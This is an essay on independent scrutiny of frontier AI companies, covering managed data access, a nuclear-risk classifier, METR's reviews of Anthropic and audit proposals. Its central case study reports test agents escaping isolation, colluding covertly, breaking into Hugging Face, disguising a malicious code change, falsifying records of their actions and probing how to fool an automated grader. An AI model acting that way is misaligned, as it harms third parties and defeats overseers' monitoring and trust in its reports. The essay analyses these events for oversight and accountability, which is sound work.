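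The published paper leaves out some of the data and code. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva nonprofit, holds this material and sorts it into tiers by how dangerous it could be, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software. Researchers may apply for access by giving their identity, affiliation and intended use. A biosecurity committee reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes confidentiality terms. The arrangement also allows material to be released once the danger has passed, and another organisation to take over if IBBIS cannot continue.

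This lets other scientists check the study without putting the designs online, but IBBIS, which controls access, is not fully independent of the authors. One of them, Tessa Alexanian, is its technical lead. Anyone who suspects that the patches work less well than reported must therefore ask an author's own organisation for the data. People who know the subject well enough to judge the danger will often have such ties, so the best remedy may be to allow appeals to someone outside IBBIS. Scientists without a recognised institution could also struggle to prove a legitimate need.

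AI companies could place test questions and model answers under a similar arrangement. So far the idea has spread mainly to the AI tools themselves, as in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026).

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. Scientists at approved organisations get a more useful model, but approval does not give them access to the evidence behind the company's safety tests.

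### The nuclear classifier

A company has more trouble judging nuclear risks by itself because governments classify much of the relevant knowledge. In April 2024, staff at the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude models. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that they worked in a top secret environment. After a year of red-teaming, the agency gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons rather than energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff were allowed to see.

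Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations as concerning or harmless. The NNSA could not share all it knew, and Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so they tested the classifier on artificial prompts. Anthropic wrote these from examples the agency supplied, and the agency checked that the classifier's scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then refined its approach and repeated the process.

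In August 2025, Anthropic reported that its classifier for detecting concerning nuclear conversations was 96% accurate, a figure repeated in Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). It also reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* gives the number of prompts as more than 300.

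Anthropic did not state what share of the test prompts were concerning, but it can be calculated from these figures. All the errors were missed concerning prompts. They made up 5.2% of the concerning prompts and 3.8% of all prompts, so about 73% of all prompts (3.8 divided by 5.2) were concerning. If there were just over 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. Flagging none of those 80 is encouraging, but it is statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 4%.

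In real use, where dangerous nuclear conversations are rare, even a much lower false-alarm rate would matter. If one in every 1,000 conversations were concerning and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the others, it would raise about ten false alarms for every real case it caught. After deployment, Anthropic found that the classifier had wrongly flagged conversations about news from the Middle East. A further step that reviewed flagged conversations together identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running.

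Outsiders could not check the list of warning signs, the prompts or the kinds of question that the classifier missed. The announcement included no results from the NNSA's year of red-teaming and no error rates for real conversations. Anthropic also did not say whether the final figures came from new prompts or from ones it had already used to improve the classifier, which would inflate the figures.

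There is good reason to keep the warning signs secret, since a weapons-maker could use them to avoid detection. Publishing the number of harmless prompts, the false-alarm rate in real use, and whether the final test was new seems unlikely to help a weapons-maker. For the classified part, another group of cleared nuclear experts could write its own prompts, run them through the classifier and publish only the error rates.

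## The outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI had to decide what to disclose about a test of its models' hacking skills that had led to an attack on Hugging Face. The test environment was meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. But the agents found an unauthorised way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack, which reached parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

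Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI acknowledged its models' role on July 21. Fortune (2026) reported three days later that AI executives were demanding more details, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions, saying the company was still investigating. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, the head of Hugging Face asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack so others in the industry could study them. On July 29, OpenAI (2026) announced that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, would assess how the models had behaved. Redwood studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be misaligned.

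### The terms of the investigation

Three people carried out the work: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, who was under contract to METR. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe the terms in detail. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions:

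- Which models took part, and were they in internal use, only under test, or never intended for release?
- What prompts and instructions did the agents receive?
- What did the agents do, and in what order?
- What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
- Did they take active steps to conceal their actions?
- Did they collaborate significantly, and how?
- Did the nature of the test contribute to their misbehaviour?

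The first six resemble questions that METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh.

OpenAI also set the period the investigation covered, June 26 to July 13. It told the investigators that the period began when a model first gained administrator access to the software the agents used to communicate, and ended with the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Almost all the evidence they reviewed came from July 7 or later. The evidence included about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis, worth about $400,000.

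OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could publish the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information from their report. According to the report's redaction statement, OpenAI made no cuts important to the conclusions except those noted in the text. The statement does not cover the changes the investigators made to the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments on drafts.

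The agreement put all other questions out of scope, so outsiders could learn a good deal about the models' conduct but very little about OpenAI's. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, the company's own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. They did not study the agents' unauthorised communication during training, which had begun in May, or their break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after July 13. They also did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

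### What changed between the first visit and the third

The original plan was a single two-day visit. The investigators began on the evening of July 29 with about 80 transcripts and a partial copy of the agents' messages. They asked for more material and received about 200 more transcripts, along with the full set of messages, which arrived late on the final day. Their first draft warned that they could not draw confident conclusions.

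During their second visit, on August 5 and 6, the outside investigators checked how much of the incident their transcripts covered. In a random sample of 100 messages, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent whose transcript they had. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. OpenAI had selected the transcripts by searching for signs of particular steps in the intrusion, and this search evidently missed most of what the agents did.

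The investigators had proposed a broader set of data on August 3. They had also offered to go ahead without it as long as they could describe the gaps, and OpenAI chose that option because assembling the data would take substantial extra time. After the check gave a poor result, OpenAI assembled a much fuller set and invited them back for August 15 and 16. This time it used a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The investigators drew another 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact action that produced them. They believed they had also found the agents behind six more.

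The fuller data led the investigators to two findings that a report written after their first visit would not have contained. First, agents had falsified the records of some of their own actions, which an earlier search for deception had missed. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained falsified records, although all the cases the investigators found were small and obvious experiments. Second, the investigators had misread a term that kept appearing in the messages. It was the name of an agent, usually one that had handed out hundreds of assignments to others, but they had taken it for a phase of a joint project.

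The investigators also explained the agents' motive differently from OpenAI. In July, OpenAI had said that the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to the test and had gone to Hugging Face to get one. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to generate the answers within hours of making contact. But the agents wrongly believed that an automated grader would also check how they had obtained the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, so that they could fool it.

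If the agents had only been trying to get the answers, hiding the answers better might have prevented the incident. But agents that put days of work into deceiving a grader are a problem for any company that relies on automated checks, and OpenAI relies on them heavily.

### Why some things stayed unknown

The limits on the investigation had several causes, and for one of them the investigators reported no reason.

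| Limit | Main reason |
|---|---|
| No access to the model behind most of the attack | Security: OpenAI had locked it down after the incident |
| No direct access to data on OpenAI's systems, only requests | None stated; security is plausible |
| Names of some affected outside services withheld | Security and the privacy of those services |
| No more than thirty raw excerpts from chains of thought | Intellectual property |
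| Details of the main model's training and use, and some quantities, removed | Intellectual property |
| Broader data not provided in early August | Time |
| Most of the analysis done by an AI model | Time, given the volume of data |
| Safeguards, training causes, OpenAI's infrastructure and remediation not studied | Choice of scope |

The unavailable model was an internal research system that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. Without it, the investigators could read what the agents had done, but could not rerun the test with changes, such as a clearer instruction, to see whether the agents would still have misbehaved. Locking down a model that has just broken into another company is a reasonable precaution, but OpenAI could still allow supervised experiments later,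 once it has an isolated system it trusts.

Most of the remaining agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that the investigators used to analyse the transcripts. The investigators had little chance of reading all 1,300 transcripts themselves, because many ran to several million tokens. Even if each had only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours for one transcript and more than 30 years of full-time work for all of them.

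The investigators spot-checked GPT-5.6 Sol's work and found errors, including a large amount of data missing from an early chart. The model also often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a routine one, and the model's summary did not make the deception clear. When the investigators had the case reviewed again, the second analysis suggested that the first might have overstated how serious it was, partly because other agents had approved the change. The investigators saw no outright lies in the model's work, but said they might have missed some.

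Using a rival company's model would have reduced this conflict of interest, but it would have meant sending OpenAI's raw chains of thought to a competitor. A model with openly available weights, running on OpenAI's own computers, would have avoided both problems. Hugging Face had used open models in its own reconstruction of the attack. An open model might have made more mistakes, but having it recheck even a sample of the transcripts would have helped show whether GPT-5.6 Sol was judging the agents too leniently.

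Fear of misuse explains little of what stayed unknown. OpenAI attributed nearly all the redactions marked in the investigators' report to intellectual property. On the same day, it published its own report, in which it identified specific software flaws and traced the agents' path from system to system. Those details are more obviously useful to a hacker than the size of an agent's computing budget, which OpenAI removed from the investigators' report. OpenAI had already told the software's developer about the flaws, so publishing them was less risky than it would have been in July.

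OpenAI may still have held back some technical detail for safety reasons. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI's report contained no code and was less technical than Hugging Face's account of the attack. But including code would not have answered the questions that the investigators could not pursue.

The cuts for intellectual property may also reflect a worry about acceleration, since OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and to work well with other agents. But OpenAI did not give that reason.

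The limit on raw excerpts is harder to justify. The investigators had included more than 100 in their private report to OpenAI. The 70 or so they could not publish verbatim would be far too little text for a rival to train a model on. OpenAI also printed more than a dozen excerpts of its own choosing in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The investigators paraphrased many of the excerpts they could not publish, but they left one out because they were too unsure of its meaning to paraphrase it. It concerned whether an agent thought it could get past the grader by falsifying its records, and readers might have wanted to interpret that for themselves.

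The choice of scope left the largest gaps, and it weakened some findings that were in scope. OpenAI copied the agents' messages on July 20, a day after agents gained control of the system that stored them. The agents could have edited or deleted messages beforehand. The investigators thought this unlikely, but they lacked the transcripts from after July 13 that might have settled the question.

### OpenAI's own report

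OpenAI's 37-page technical report covers much of what the outside investigation excluded, including several missed warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent use a message board and get onto the internet. On June 27, a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were communicating in the same improvised way, and the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it. Agents overloaded the software in early July, and OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing on July 7. The attack on Hugging Face began within days. OpenAI did not discover its agents' part in it until July 20, a week after the attack ended.

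OpenAI also traced some of the behaviour to training. In one run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly probed systems they were not supposed to touch as training went on, and some earned rewards for doing so. Serious cases of unauthorised communication also became more common.

These embarrassing admissions make the report more credible. However, Wijk and colleagues did not see it before publication and had no mandate to confirm its claims. OpenAI said that the security company CrowdStrike had helped validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was among the experts retained to assist OpenAI's lawyers, which is a different job from reporting to the public.

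The programs that monitor agents' chains of thought were not running on these tests. OpenAI says that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This claim needs outside checking because the company had already used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour. An outsider would want to know how the older version would have done, and how many false alarms staff would have had to deal with that week.

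The two reports also appear to conflict over the falsified records. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it had observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found false outputs in the transcripts that OpenAI had given them. Both statements could be true if graders and monitors use a different record, or if OpenAI was referring only to attempts to rewrite earlier entries. Readers cannot tell which, although the answer affects how far they can trust the monitoring that OpenAI has since expanded. The investigators could have asked OpenAI about this if they had been able to read its draft before publication, as OpenAI had read theirs.

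Forlini noticed that the exact prompt OpenAI gave the agents was also missing, and the company did not respond to her question about it. One of the agreed questions for Wijk and colleagues covered the prompt, but their published answer only summarises the instructions. According to the summary, OpenAI told the agents to use one specified weakness in the target software and said that they would fail if they used any other approach. The exact wording could show how clearly OpenAI had told the agents what was off limits.

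### An "excellent precedent"?

Wijk and colleagues thought the exercise set "an excellent precedent" for independent investigations of misalignment. OpenAI had brought them in while its own inquiry was under way, answered their questions, and shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. When their checks showed the data was incomplete, OpenAI gave them more.

METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They wrote that this pressure had affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but that they stood by their conclusions.

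Critics objected that three people and seven questions were far too few for an incident of this size. Some refused to call the work independent, because OpenAI could edit the report and would decide whether to invite the same people back after the next incident. One wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. Others thought the investigation was too limited but much better than having only OpenAI's account.

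The critics are right about the company's control, but the record of the three visits suggests the investigation was more than publicity. OpenAI helped show that its first selection of transcripts was inadequate, then supplied evidence that led to a more troubling report. But the arrangement is a weak precedent because so much of OpenAI's cooperation was voluntary. Another company could offer the same initial terms, decline to extend them after two days, and still say it had followed OpenAI's example.

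A better agreement would let investigators return whenever a check showed that they were missing much of the evidence. It would also let them choose the questions, or at least publish any the company refused and its reasons. The published terms explain why OpenAI chose its dates, but not why it excluded its safeguards or its response to early warnings. OpenAI has since disclosed in its own report that staff let the test continue after the June 27 alert. Letting outsiders ask who made that decision and what they knew at the time would not help a hacker or a rival.

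## METR's reviews of Anthropic and the evidence withheld from the public

METR has spent far longer checking Anthropic than it spent on the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI. Between October 2025 and November 2026, it published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and an assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and it saw confidential material for all of them. In the early reviews, METR commented on what Anthropic had cut from its own reports, but by the end of this period Anthropic was cutting most of METR's best evidence from METR's report.

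### The first three reviews

Anthropic's 2025 pilot report assessed sabotage risk, the danger that a model acting on its own would contribute to a later catastrophe. The company argued that this risk was very low, though not negligible, for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR drafts both with and without the cuts it planned for publication. METR asked for more evidence, Anthropic provided it in writing and in conversation, and both sides revised their documents several times.

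METR (2025) read both drafts, so it could judge the cuts directly, and it found that the reasons Anthropic had given in public justified them on balance. METR also admitted that its methods would not have worked against a developer trying to game the review.

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again from an unredacted copy. Anthropic also shared a draft of its own stress-testing review of the report, which let METR compare the company's argument with internal criticism. METR got answers to more than two dozen questions and thought Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly. It reviewed two versions of the report, dated February 11 and March 3, and published both reviews with an account of how they differed.

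The May review was much harsher. Anthropic had claimed in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Part of its evidence was a survey about how its staff used the model. METR (2026) thought the survey showed little about the risk, because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse and people tend to answer such questions unreliably. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", a small mistake that readers could hardly have spotted from the company's summary of the results.

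METR also made the more basic objection that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research, and add to the danger, well before completely automating that research.

METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. Someone told only that METR accepted the conclusion would not know that it had a low opinion of Anthropic's argument.

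Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions in this report. But the report relied heavily on evidence that stayed private, such as internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR explained in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that it had not reviewed whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate. An evaluator who checks only redactions will not notice evidence that a company never included in its report.

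### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's next risk report, published on August 14, 2026, covers the period up to July 15, according to The Next Web. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) updated the company's threshold for the automation of AI research. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company kept its rating of the risk at "low" but with less confidence, because its best tests no longer registered improvements.

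In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." From the private figures, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 on one of the company's leading indicators. METR thought it would have been more informative to describe the result as about two than as below two.

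The public statement matched Anthropic's best guess, so it was not false, but it would have been equally true if the estimated speed-up had been 1.2. Readers of the public version could not have known how close the estimate was to 2, or that Anthropic thought the actual speed-up might already have passed 2. They also could not have known that Anthropic suspected its central estimate was too high, which counts in the company's favour.

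The missing detail was relevant to whether Anthropic had reached one of its own warning thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public wording gave readers less reason to suspect this.

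Fear of helping rivals does not explain the omission well. A competitor who already knew that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research significantly, but by less than double, would have gained little from learning that the estimate was close to 2. Less than three months later, Anthropic let METR publish a figure of about 2 for the company's overall acceleration. Anthropic may have preferred a simple statement to a shaky estimate, but it could have published the estimate and explained its doubts about it.

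### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

About two and a half full-time-equivalent METR staff worked on the November assessment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29, and conducted about 15 interviews. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

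*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which included data on several stages of training, test scores for internal models, and Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up and forecasts for a future model. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

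METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR estimated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

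The true uncertainty is wider than this interval, which does not account for the choice of analysis method. Bot Mutiny reports that other analyses of the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been understated, or that its models might be less tuned to such tests than rivals' models. Overall, METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. News summaries omitted much of this, including AP (2026), which described Anthropic as developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier.

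METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, although other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the change. If Anthropic's overall pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its old level. So Anthropic's August statement, which concerned only AI's contribution, could still have been correct in the autumn.

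The assessment gave outsiders some evidence they could not have gathered themselves. Mowshowitz notes that the scores of publicly released models could be explained by one jump in ability and an otherwise steady pace. When the internal models are included, that explanation no longer fits, and the estimated speed-up rises from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Even Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

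But Anthropic had redacted most of METR's best evidence. For example, METR could report that it had found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic removed the analysis of potential bottlenecks, so outsiders have to take arguably the most alarming finding in the assessment largely on trust.

Mowshowitz reads METR as hinting that the withheld evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That may be true, but METR also wrote that its staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to interpret what they had seen. Other experts might have found the evidence more or less worrying than METR did.

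The reason METR quoted for the redactions was that the information could accelerate other AI developers. A month later, in a letter to a British parliamentary committee, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland also gave a commercial reason, calling the information "highly commercially sensitive" (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Readers can't tell how many of the passages Anthropic would have redacted for safety reasons alone.

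### How to read a redaction statement

METR could warn readers about the missing evidence because it had secured the right to publish a redaction statement. METR and the company first agree on what the company may remove from METR's report. METR then gives the company a draft, and the company chooses what to cut. METR cannot reveal the removed material, but it may say whether the company made any cuts and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. Where it can, METR also describes the kind of evidence removed.

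METR published three pieces on Anthropic that autumn. It had much wider access for the two November pieces than for the October review, and both had the same, better redaction terms.

| Publication | What METR used | What Anthropic could remove | What METR disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment review, October 20 | The private August risk report | Any passage, or the whole review | No redactions |
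| Automated research review, November 5 | The private report and extensive internal data | Any non-public information | Descriptions of all the important redactions |
| Acceleration assessment, November 5 | Internal data and staff interviews | Any non-public information | Loss of most of the most informative evidence |

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had a veto over their work. They said that Anthropic made no redactions and that they did not change any conclusions during its review. That statement is reassuring, but less so given the veto, because if Anthropic had blocked publication, readers would have seen neither the review nor the statement. They also called their review "relatively lightweight" because they based it only on the company's private report.

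In its statement on the November assessment, METR said that its conclusions rested partly on evidence readers could not see. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the secret information. Readers can therefore treat the published calculation as only part of METR's case, but they can't tell from the statement whether the missing evidence would make them more or less confident in METR's conclusions.

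METR also decides which cuts are important enough to mention. In its earlier report on four AI companies, METR acknowledged that this judgement was subjective and that some interesting supporting details had been removed without a note. A clean statement therefore means that METR thought nothing important was missing, though lesser details may have been cut.

Anthropic announced better terms in October. The Ukrainian news article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) quotes the company as saying it would give up its veto and limit redactions to narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR may also say whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted content.

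These terms are narrower than the right METR described three weeks later, which allowed the removal of any non-public information. The November assessment had begun in August, which may explain the difference. The new terms might not have kept much more of the evidence public, since a category covering research methods could justify many of the same cuts. Still, it would have helped readers if METR had said plainly whether the cuts were justified, as it did in 2025.

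### Publishing the evidence or trusting the evaluator

Anthropic's redactions conflict with evidence transparency, a principle that Ajeya Cotra of METR had defended six weeks before the assessment came out. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. Readers would then have to trust METR's honesty but not its scientific judgement.

She argues that published evidence helps AI companies learn from one another. Before they can agree on serious safety standards, they need to know what their competitors do in enough detail to try it themselves. Social and legal obstacles make it hard to share such details privately, so companies rely on papers, system cards and risk reports.

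This argument fits the November assessment less well than Cotra's others do. Another company could usefully copy METR's published calculation to measure its own acceleration, but a detailed account of how AI speeds up Anthropic's research could also show that company how to speed up its own. The argument applies better to safety methods, such as ways of monitoring agents, which a company can adopt without learning how to train a stronger model.

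The case for involving outside scientists is much stronger here. Cotra points out that their incentives differ from those of company staff, since they could suffer from a loss of control over AI but have much less to gain from faster progress. They can already use METR's published range of results to dispute its choice of method. Their opinions would be most useful on the bottlenecks and on the evidence that left both METR and Anthropic unsure, but they can't examine the former or reinterpret the latter.

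Cotra's remaining argument is that published evidence lets people evaluate the evaluators. Careless or overly friendly evaluators are easier to detect if they have to explain their evidence and methods. METR's May review allows this kind of scrutiny, because anyone can read its specific complaints about the survey and decide whether they are fair. The November assessment allows it only in part, because it was published without most of its best evidence. Cotra had written of the report on the Hugging Face incident that, for a careful reader, "your interpretation of what it means is about as good as mine," but readers of the November assessment don't have enough of the evidence for that to be true.

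Cotra accepts that evaluators cannot publish everything. They have limited time, and companies will insist on protecting intellectual property. In the Hugging Face investigation, her team published an account of its methods but not its prompts or code.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic gave misuse and commercial sensitivity as its reasons for not publishing everything. It would instead give trusted evaluators deep access, including to material the public could not see, and they would then share "evidence and reasoned conclusions". Anthropic wanted the evaluators to be experts and to own no shares in the company they evaluated.

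The October announcement followed a public pledge by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a White House accord in which companies promised to work with outside evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic encouraged its own staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Apollo Research, another evaluator, supports this kind of access. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose earlier in development. The argument is sound, though Apollo has an interest in the idea because it hopes to become an embedded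 evaluator itself.

Preparing for outside scrutiny can also make a company check its own work better. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic discovered that its search for security incidents had missed some transcripts. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. This answered a question from Representative Casar's office, which had asked about the other three incidents and whether there were more. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company then widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to 481 million. The company found no other incidents of similar or worse severity.

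Access has narrowed the gap between what Anthropic knows and what METR knows, as the company intended, but it has done less to inform everyone else. Anthropic promised that evaluators would share both evidence and conclusions. In November, METR could share its main conclusions but less than half of its most informative evidence. EconoTimes reports a related point from Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, who said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Other researchers cannot repeat an analysis if Anthropic has removed the data.

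Because the public cannot see the withheld evidence, it has to rely on its trust in METR. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR does not deserve that much trust. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks that rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic. He also argues that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has.

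METR's record partly answers the objection about independence. In May it said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, which an evaluator anxious to please would have avoided. The November assessment is weaker evidence of its independence, because Anthropic broadly agreed with the findings and Amodei had already been calling for the industry to slow down. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks, but a bank cannot remove its examiners.

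On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. White refused on December 4, but acknowledged that the decision "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The same day, Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a committee in private.

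Byrne is right that a danger from publication does not by itself justify refusing a confidential copy. Anthropic could still argue that a committee of politicians is more likely to leak than a small team of evaluators, or less able to interpret the data. It could address both concerns by letting a few members read the assessment in a secure room, with METR's staff present to answer questions.

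## Auditors with confidential access: the 2026 proposal and a four-company pilot

Politicians who read METR's full assessment in a secure room would still have to take the underlying data on trust. An auditor with the right access could check the data, keep the company's secrets and publish a conclusion, as accountants do with company finances. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes what this would involve for AI. Its 48 authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which both do this kind of work and might get more of it if companies adopted the proposal.

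The 2026 proposal defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous checking by a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information. The auditor verifies the company's claims about safety and security, and also evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards, which may come from the law, industry practice or the company's own policies. If auditors only verified claims, a company could pass easily by claiming very little.

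Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can still mislead. A company may control its main product well but give an internal model far more freedom, or secure its public service but leave its stored weights poorly protected. In the Hugging Face incident six months after the proposal, an audit limited to OpenAI's released products would have missed the internal model behind most of the attack.

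### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ in how much the auditor accepts without checking, so the proposal sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level includes the access given at the levels below it. The cost estimates are rough.

| Level | Length and cost | Access | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; its chain of thought; a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
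| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | A partial view of model internals; samples of training logs; computing records; past incidents; interviews across departments | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All weights and training data; any process or decision; continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
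| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

An AAL-1 auditor relies heavily on the company's own statements. After three weeks of testing, it might report finding no evidence that one system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack, but it could say little about the company's other systems. Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first audits at this level.

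At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself. It reruns some of the company's tests, checks that the model it examined is the one in use, and compares release records with the written policy. These checks could expose sloppy work or a company that reported only its best results. The auditor still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it.

An AAL-3 auditor largely drops that assumption. The auditor stays for years, may look into anything, and reviews major decisions as the company makes them. By accounting for the company's computing power, the auditor could also rule out a secret training run above an agreed size. AAL-4 is meant to work even against a company determined to cheat. Brundage and colleagues envision uses such as verifying a US-China agreement on AI safety, and they expect AAL-4 to need cryptographic checks that are not yet practical for frontier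 models.

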